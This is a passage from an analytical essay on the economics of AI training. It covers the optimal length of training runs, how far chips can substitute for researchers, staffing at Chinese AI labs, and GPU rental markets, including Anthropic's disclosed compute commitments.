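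where H₀ is the speed available today. The developer keeps the speed and the recipe it had at the start. Delaying the start by a short time raises the speed by g times the delay, as a proportion, but also shortens the run. If the run would have lasted L years, the share of it lost is the delay divided by L. The gain and the loss balance when g = 1/L, so the best length is

**T − S = 1/g**

Setting the derivative of C with respect to S to zero gives the same answer. For growth of fourfold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, and the best run lasts 0.72 years, about 8.7 months. With a deadline two years away, the choices look like this:

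| Length of run | Wait before starting | Speed (today = 1) | Work done, in months at today's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | none | 1.0 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4.0 | 48 |
| 8.7 months | 15.3 months | 5.9 | 51 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 8.0 | 48 |
| 3 months | 21 months | 11.3 | 34 |

Starting immediately gives the worst result, less than half of what the best run achieves. A six-month run, somewhat shorter than the best, loses only 6 percent of the possible work, but a three-month run loses a third.

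The benefit of delaying a training run depends on what improves while the developer waits. According to 2022 estimates, each year computing speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold, algorithms improved 1.7-fold, and training budgets grew 2.8-fold.

| What the developer gains by waiting | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Better hardware | 3.6 years |
| Better hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Better hardware and a bigger budget | 9.1 months |
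| All three | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Adding chips during the run weakens the case for waiting, because the developer can spend new money as it arrives. Algorithms are harder to change partway through, so the prospect of better ones is still a reason to start later. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026. The article's summary still gives a limit of less than three months for developers that can't add chips, which appears to predate a 2023 correction.

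Their estimate for algorithms came from image recognition and was probably too low for language models. Epoch AI now uses yearly progress of 3-fold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware, or about fourfold combined. The resulting limit is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, equivalent to 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. With the same hardware trend, these give limits of roughly 7 to 9 months.

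The model has two weaknesses. Hardware improves in jumps every year or two, so waiting a few months often does not get a developer a better chip. A company can also use its chips for other work before and after a run, which makes buying them late much cheaper than the formula implies. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 research program run with Epoch, raises both points and tests the model on 95 training runs. The average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, and researchers in the open-source group EleutherAI said they did not plan runs this way. The post concludes with more than 95 percent confidence that the model does not describe how developers have chosen the length of their runs.

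That criticism is convincing as an account of how people make the decision, but it is a weaker objection to the limit itself. Most of g now comes from algorithms, so even without hardware progress, threefold algorithmic progress would give a limit of 11 months. The longest of the 95 runs took six months, which exceeded only the tightest version of the limit, 5.4 months. The limit also applies to developers who never calculate it, because a company that trains for two years will probably see a rival start later and finish with a better model. GPT-4.5's status tracker illustrates this. If the run had really taken two years, it would have ended in 2026 with a recipe from 2024.

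Recent training runs have been much shorter than the limit. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1's largest model in about three months, and GPT-4.5 took an estimated three to five and a half months. According to gw, outsiders estimate that today's largest runs take three to four months. In a reply to the 2023 post, an Epoch staff member suggested the simpler explanation that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late.

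Epoch AI expects growing run lengths to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If the largest runs in late 2026 took three to four months, they would not reach 8.6 months until about 2029 at the same growth rate.

The limit may also be falling. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If algorithms were now improving tenfold a year, the best length for a training run would be only 4.6 months. gw suggests a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI fixed long-standing pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly with chips it already had. In that case, much of the recent drop in loss would be a one-time gain, and the rate of algorithmic improvement might not have changed much. The loss figures alone aren't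 enough to tell which explanation is right.

The limit on run length explains why a developer with plenty of chips may be right to spend months on experiments before committing the chips to a final run. If progress cuts the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, three more months of research would cut it by about a quarter. The limit does not explain why countries train few models, because shorter runs leave room for more of them.

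### A quicker method instead of a larger run

OpenAI faced this choice after GPT-4.5. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to limited time.

Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced the first reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one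 with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test.

OpenAI's earlier models show how large the benefit could be. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining, scored between them.

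OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Bigger models are slower to run, so each post-training experiment takes more time and compute, and OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at writing code, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

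The cost of serving users may also have mattered. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5's price at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. Epoch AI thinks cost was not necessarily decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it (distillation). That reply is only partly persuasive, since OpenAI was short of time and would still have had to train the large model first.

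GPT-5's smaller final training run did not free OpenAI's chips for more models. The company's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Most of the extra compute went into working out how to use the new methods.

Microsoft AI acknowledges that distillation is faster, but it built MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling another company's model because it wanted more control over the result. OpenAI's preference for small runs was probably temporary. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training could not keep growing so fast for much more than another year. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly in 2026, which fits that prediction, but better algorithms could also have caused the drop.

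### Whether developers run out of chips or time first

The opposing view is that research takes so long because there aren't enough chips. Researchers have more ideas than they can test, so they queue for computing time, and a company with twice as many chips would get its answers sooner. The GPT-5 case partly supports this. Epoch AI says that going further would have required more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or the time for, but it doesn't say how much each shortage mattered.

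OpenAI staff said that compute was largely what limited them up to and including GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on, good data was the tighter limit for some purposes. One of them said that compute no longer constrained the best models the company could produce. That remark was about pretraining in early 2025, before reinforcement learning took up much of the industry's compute. OpenAI almost doubled its spending on R&D compute that year, so it was clearly still short of chips for some of its work.

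Pilz and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in the compute used for the largest training runs, well above the 2.5-fold growth of the leading supercomputers. If progress depended on experiments close to full size, developers should have been able to run fewer of them each year, and progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This doesn't rule out a shortage of compute, because experiments can grow in proportion to the final run and still be affordable. A developer can run 500 tests, each with a thousandth of the final run's compute, for half the cost of that run, whether it costs $1 million or $100 million.

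Compute and time can also partly replace each other. A developer short of chips can choose its tests more carefully, and one short of time can test many options at once and discard most of the results. More chips would probably shorten the cycle at most large companies, but less than proportionally, because some tests would still have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The cycle also depends on how many skilled researchers a company has to devise the tests and interpret the results.

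Under both views, today's chips would produce about the same number of models, because a chip is unavailable to train another GPT-4 whether it is running a queued experiment or waiting for a researcher to finish a design. The views differ on what additional chips would do. If queues are the main problem, a country that adds chips should soon see better models and perhaps more of them, provided the chips reach the developers with the queues. In China, a leading laboratory can have long waits while data centers elsewhere are half empty.

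## How the supply of skilled staff limits the use of compute

Half-empty data centers might be used more fully if more people knew how to train large models. Experienced staff are scarce enough that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year. But the teams behind recent models are fairly small, and the leaders of China's best laboratories complain mostly about chips.

### What people do that chips cannot

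Researchers choose which experiments to run, and a bad choice can use as many chip-hours as a good one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, or "experimental taste", as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher who reaches a given score in 20 hours has twice the taste of one who needs 40. In the study, 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked on research problems with up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while an AI agent wrote the code. The best AI model tested beat the best human attempts by a factor of about 2.3, so the skill may not stay scarce.

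Engineers also have to keep thousands of chips working in step. Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring a large training run takes rules of thumb and on-the-spot decisions. Few people get the chance to learn these skills. The median published paper on foundation models (large, general-purpose models) used four chips and had five authors, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). Someone who has only worked at that scale has never had to find one faulty server among thousands. Even experts often guess wrong, as OpenAI's staff did when they voted on the cause of the faults in GPT-4.5's training.

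Judging data may take the most time of all. In July 2026, a transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked online. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. In the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says that half of the company's core researchers are labeling data. He adds that time, not money, limits how fast DeepSeek can expand this work.

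### How many people a model takes

Developers usually list everyone who contributed to a model in the report they publish with it. The research and engineering list for DeepSeek-V4 has nearly 300 people, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 80. Two South Korean models had smaller teams, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

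| Model | Country | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | China | nearly 300 |
| MiniMax-M2 | China | more than 80 |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 52 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 43 |

The contributor lists are only a rough guide because they don't show how long each person worked on the model. Solar Open 2's list includes 13 people outside the core team, many of them university researchers. A.X K2's list is more informative because it divides the staff by job: 20 people worked on data, 18 on the model, 3 on business and compliance, and only 2 on computing infrastructure.

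China's chips could in theory train 1,500 GPT-4-sized models, but this would take 75,000 people if every model needed its own team of 50 for a year. The real number would be lower, since teams can share code and training methods, but it would still far exceed the few hundred who built DeepSeek-V4.

AI developers spend less on staff than on computing. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. Staff accounted for 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23 percent of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Both companies spent roughly two and a half to three times as much on R&D compute as on staff. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staff from other costs, but together they made up 30 percent of expenses.

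These shares suggest roughly how much more research each company could do with more people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result from economics. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's share of the spending equals the percentage by which research would grow with 1 percent more of that input. Staff make up about a quarter of what MiniMax and Z.ai spend on staff and R&D compute combined. So 10 percent more staff would increase research by about 2.5 to 3 percent, and 10 percent more R&D compute would increase it by a little over 7 percent.

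The calculation counts all employees as researchers, which overstates what the companies spend on research staff. It also assumes the companies can buy as many chips as they want at the going price. Export controls prevent that, so extra chips would probably be worth even more to them than the calculation implies.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

Spending shares describe small changes. To predict what happens when a country gets ten times as many chips and no more researchers, economists need to know how easily one can stand in for the other. They often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

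**F = (γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where p = 1 − 1/σ**

F is the amount of effective research, K is research compute, L is the researchers' labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company minimizing its costs will increase its compute per researcher if wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers, is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the company can do. When σ is 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

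Suppose compute and labor have equal weight and both start at 1, then compute rises to 10 while the staff stays the same. If compute substitutes easily for labor, say σ = 2, then p is one half. The square root of 10 is 3.16, its average with 1 is 2.08, and squaring that gives 4.3, so the company does 4.3 times as much research with the same staff.

For poor substitution, σ = 0.7 is a reasonable choice, because *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites it as an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With this value, p is −0.43, and the same steps give only 2.4 times as much research.

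| Chips, with staff fixed | Research if σ = 2 | Research if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times as many | 30 times | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | at most 5 times |

Even if compute is a poor substitute for skilled staff, a company gets some benefit from the first tenfold increase in compute. The next tenfold increase adds much less, and after that the company would be better off hiring.

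### What company records show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research would run short of chips. The reverse question, whether a country would run short of people, also depends on σ. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

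Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, at 2.58 when they measured research compute directly, which means that chips and researchers replace each other easily. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the company's largest models. A negative value makes no sense in this economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra chips are useless without extra people.

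The two answers differ because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. A dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year, but the largest runs grow about fivefold, so an experiment of that size costs about 3.7 times as much as the year before. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, which looks as if they were substituting compute for staff. But they also kept paying for large experiments as these became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

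Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most years, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would matter little, but any change over time would distort the results. The estimate based on experiments is affected most, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

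The higher estimate of σ is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculated prices. With another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make chips and researchers weak complements. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moved σ from above 1 to below it.

A reader of the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum raised further problems with the prices. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, whose value has risen enormously since 2017, and some get part of their compute, perhaps not at market prices, through partnerships such as Amazon's with Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Compute and research grew together for years, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

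No later work has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. They called the 2025 findings inconclusive and cited no newer estimate. They suggest that the best test would be for a company to randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets. A much cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

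Opinions are divided on how far extra research labor can make up for limited compute. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a hypothetical 900-fold increase in research labor. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably hold progress back. Forethought, a research organization, argues that substituting labor for compute is probably easier in AI research than similar substitutions are in the industries economists usually study.

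Others assume a middle value. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets σ to 1 in one version of its model. If compute grew half as fast, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would fall by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent if staff growth slowed as well. Having plenty of researchers therefore makes up for very little of the missing compute in that model.

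The true value is probably between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, because developers can learn a lot from small experiments but still need some near full size. Companies have been adding staff as well as chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the total number of chips grew about 3.3-fold.

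A company that uses ten times as many chips to train models ten times larger can run about the same number of experiments as before, so the same researchers may be able to keep up. If it instead trained ten times as many models of the old size, it would need many more people. That may be another reason why developers have mostly used their extra chips for bigger models.

### Where researchers work and what they earn

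DeepSeek's staff are the best-documented group of AI researchers in China. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the people named on seven DeepSeek papers. Their number grew from 223 to 356 in a year, and 31 of them appear on all seven.

Of the 271 researchers with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the core 31. China can evidently train strong AI researchers at home. Liang has long hired on that basis, and CGTN (2025) quotes him as saying that experience matters less in the long run than basic ability, creativity and passion.

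Among the DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Researchers who went to the United States and stayed would rarely appear on a DeepSeek paper, so this figure does not show what share of Chinese researchers return home. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) states that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

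Pay is probably one reason some developers lack skilled staff. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also says that companies with the most compute pay "exorbitant amounts" for the best people and often poach them from one another.

High pay for AI researchers reflects their scarcity, but also how much compute each one controls. OpenAI projected about $9 billion of R&D compute spending for 2025. A researcher whose choices made all of that compute 1 percent more productive would be worth $90 million a year to the company. At MiniMax's 2025 rate of spending, the same improvement would be worth about $1.9 million a year. A country with few chips may therefore struggle to keep its best researchers, even if it trains plenty of them.

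Chinese companies compete for staff too. DeepSeek-V4's author list marks ten people as having left, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later marks at least two more of V4's contributors as gone. According to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, at least five key researchers have gone to Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai since mid-2025. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026), an insider account that is hard to check, calls a ban on poaching staff the "hardest red line" in DeepSeek's fundraising. Losing researchers to other Chinese companies hurts DeepSeek, but it leaves China with as many experienced researchers as before and spreads their knowledge.

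### Whether people or chips are scarcer

Chinese laboratory leaders mostly say that chips are the problem. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang, in the leaked minutes, attributes all the differences with the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. Liang calls the shortage of AI talent temporary and says large-scale training will resolve it in two or three years.

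Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese companies, which already used most of theirs to serve users. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, partly disagreed. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese researchers get as much as possible out of few chips, but lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm."

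These leaders have reasons to blame chips. An executive can criticize export controls more easily than his own staff, and Liang was talking to investors whose money would help pay for more computing. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the leak angered him enough that DeepSeek paused its next funding round. His reaction makes the minutes more believable but doesn't authenticate them.

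DeepSeek's way of working supports the claim that it is short of chips. Its researchers spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing, as long as compute is available, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. DeepSeek probably needs that condition because it has more ideas than chips to test them on. But more chips wouldn't solve all its problems. Liang says continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends, needs ideas far more than computing, and good data takes time to label.

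DeepSeek's results also show that a team of a few hundred can get close to the frontier. According to the minutes, the company was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American developers, with about a twentieth of their computing power. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba have built competitive models as well, which weakens the objection that talent is still the main limit and DeepSeek's team is exceptional.

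China still has far more chips than such teams could use. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in mid-2026. That is about 0.7 percent of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's national count, and roughly 70 chips for each contributor to V4. Staffing the whole national stock at that ratio would take about 40,000 people, or 140 companies like DeepSeek. The ratio is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives an older outside guess of at least 50,000 chips, which would reduce the number of people needed to about 17,000. That number would fall further if the count left out chips that serve users, because those need few researchers.

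Chips can be the main limit for China's best laboratories while people are the main limit elsewhere in the country. Older surveys of AI researchers found a similar split. More than 500 respondents in *Resource Democratization* were more concerned about talent and data than about access to compute. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that researchers who used more compute were more concerned about a lack of it.

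Liang thinks that China has far too many companies building foundation models and that three or four will survive. If he is right, mergers and failures could concentrate more of the country's researchers and chips in fewer companies. The number of models might fall, but the best ones would probably improve.

Countries with large public supercomputers but few experienced teams ought to have the opposite problem from DeepSeek's, with more chips than their staff can use. There is little good evidence about them. South Korea offers a partial test, because its government supports domestic developers through grants and a national data program. A.X K2, which received this support, had 43 contributors, so a country does not need thousands of specialists to produce a large model of its own, though it may need many more to produce one that people prefer to the best foreign models.

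China's local data centers also seem to be underused partly for lack of skilled staff. But if staff were all they lacked, laboratories that are short of chips, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, would presumably have rented them already. The centers are small and their chips are mismatched, and hiring good engineers would only partly make up for that.

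## How capital and rental contracts limit training

At $2 per chip-hour, renting all 24.5 billion chip-hours that China's stock of chips could theoretically supply in a year would cost about $49 billion. MiniMax and Z.ai have yearly R&D compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million, which together would cover 0.7 percent of that cost.

A training run the size of GPT-4's takes about 17 million H100-hours at 35 percent utilization, which cost $34 million at $2 an hour. MiniMax's whole budget would pay for four such runs a year and Z.ai's for six, if neither company did any experiments.

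The largest American developers have far more money. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from about $16 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's spending has since been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

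| Company | Period | Spending | Share of $49 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | $141 million (R&D only) | 0.3% |
| Z.ai | Year to June 2025 | $216 million (R&D only) | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | 14% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16 billion | 33% |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | almost $40 billion | about 80% |
| OpenAI | 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | 102% |

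OpenAI could thus rent every chip China has with its 2026 budget. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but when it trains on them, it gives up the money they could have earned from other work.

### How developers rent chips

Developers rent chips from big cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and from specialists known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how rental terms vary with contract length.

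| Length | Typical customers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months, or by the hour (on-demand) | Those with small or irregular needs | Posted price, often for leftover capacity |
| Three months to about three years | Smaller laboratories and AI start-ups | Negotiated price |
| Four to five years | Large AI laboratories | Tens of thousands of chips, with the customer helping to design the cluster |

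With on-demand rental, the provider sets a price, keeps it fixed for long periods, and loses money on any chips that nobody rents. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer bears the risk of idle chips because it pays for the chips it reserved whether or not it uses them. Neoclouds like long contracts because they can borrow against these contracts to buy new chips. Sometimes a big cloud company signs the contract and rents the chips to a laboratory, taking a share of the revenue in return for bearing the risk that the laboratory can't pay.

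These terms are awkward for anyone who wants to train one model. Finishing a GPT-4-sized run in a month takes about 23,000 H100s, and clusters that big mostly come with contracts of four or five years. At $2 per GPU-hour, a month's rent would be $34 million, but a five-year contract would cost $2 billion. Providers have also begun asking for more than 20 percent of the contract price in advance. That would be at least $400 million, more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in a year.

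Small customers also had trouble renting chips in early 2026. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked had sold out completely. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, which usually hold eight chips. SemiAnalysis arranges some rental deals, so it has an interest in describing the market as difficult, but the price data mostly support its account.

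Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour. It pays $17.5 million for 8.76 million chip-hours. If the chips have work for only eight months, it gets 5.84 million useful hours, and each one costs $3 instead of $2. In general,

**price per useful hour = contract price ÷ share of the term used**

If Chinese training clusters work four months a year at 80 percent utilization, as ChinaTalk assumes, the price would rise to $7.50. A GPT-4-sized run would then cost about $126 million.

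Most developers try not to leave chips idle. A company with a take-or-pay contract pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, so it makes sense to fill idle hours with experiments that wouldn't have been worth $2 an hour. Others rent out what they don't need, and SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. Such contracts therefore probably keep more chips busy than on-demand rental would, but much of the extra work is unlikely to be final training runs.

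### Rental prices in 2026

The H100 got more expensive, although until late 2025 most people in the industry expected it to get steadily cheaper as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, reports an even faster rise for the B200, a Blackwell chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for October.

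| Date | What the price covers | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early March 2026 | B200, spot market | $2.31 |
| Six weeks later | B200, spot market | $4.95 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, actual transactions with neoclouds | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, median advertised price | $3.53 |

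The rows come from different indexes, so the rise from $1.70 to $2.74 is only approximate. If it is about right, a fixed budget bought almost 40 percent fewer chip-hours in October 2026 than a year earlier. The cost of the GPT-4-sized run would have risen from $29 million to $46 million, and renting all of China's capacity would now cost about $67 billion, not $49 billion.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for coding agents and for generated images and video. Supply also tightened. Memory prices rose sharply in January 2026, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some operators postponed or canceled new clusters. AI laboratories kept renewing their old H100 contracts, in some cases until 2028, so those chips did not return to the market. Tunguz notes that jumps in the B200's price coincided with major model releases, but there have been few such releases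 and demand was rising anyway.

The exchange operator CME planned to start trading futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on October 5, 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. These futures can protect a developer from a rise in rental prices, but they don't reserve any chips.

China's rental market is harder to use. Liu Xiaolei, an analyst at the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, describes scattered deals, inconsistent hardware and secret prices in Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). Her company sells price data, so it gains from calling the market opaque, but the variety of chips is real. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) lists H100s, A100s, H20s, Huawei's Ascend 910B and the RTX 4090, a gaming card.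 The index converts them all into units equal to one H100. A laboratory that can't tell whether an offer of Ascend chips is cheaper than one of H20s may rent neither, which could be a small part of why some Chinese centers are half empty while good chips are scarce.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed the registration a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. An amended version in November disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other compute payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in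 the third quarter, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to bring in $895 billion. Some of the contracts run for up to 20 years.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of promised cloud purchases in the October version of the S-1. Anthropic's customers had promised it only about $10.8 billion. Anthropic owes much of the $475 billion no matter how little computing it uses, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it has to expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

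Anthropic is probably less firmly bound than the headline totals imply. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, about $45 billion in all, for chips in the Colossus data centers. But either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's registration, quoted in Willison (2026). If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe less than $4 billion more.

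This flexibility seems expensive. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic got only Colossus 1, it would be paying $5.70 per H100e-hour, more than twice the price of a one-year H100 contract in March. The true price is lower because the deal also includes chips in Colossus 2, but nobody outside the companies knows how much lower.

*Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure, and that this capacity costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure spending rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue, and its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million.

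Anthropic mainly blamed short-term compute for the loss, but it also took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes such charges and stock-based pay, is a better sign of what short-term compute costs, and it fell from 19 to 15 percent.

Anthropic paid these prices because its cheaper long-term capacity wasn't ready. It had plenty of money, having raised $141 billion and still holding $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In March, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer, and by September Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that the supply of chips for rent "has gone to zero." Even a very rich developer has to wait for chips or pay extra for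 the few available now.

Most of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). To depend on them less, Anthropic is leasing dedicated capacity from other partners for $125.2 billion over five years. It also planned to sell 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even at $78, the $63 billion raised would pay for only about a year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate.

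### Two Chinese companies that rent nearly everything

MiniMax owns no training clusters. It calls this a "light-asset" strategy in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, and has used a changing list of cloud suppliers in China and Singapore. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, bought a lot of hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud companies. Renting lets both companies avoid buying chips that will soon be outdated. But it exposes them to rising prices, and they have less money than Anthropic to outbid other customers.

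MiniMax sells mostly to consumers. Its companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but the average customer spent only $5 in that time. Z.ai sells access to its models, mainly to businesses and public bodies, and installs them on customers' own machines. It may spend so little on inference because those customers supply the chips.

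Neither company's sales come close to covering the cost of its research. The table, based on Epoch AI's breakdown of their spending, compares the revenue each company has left after paying for inference with the cost of its R&D compute.

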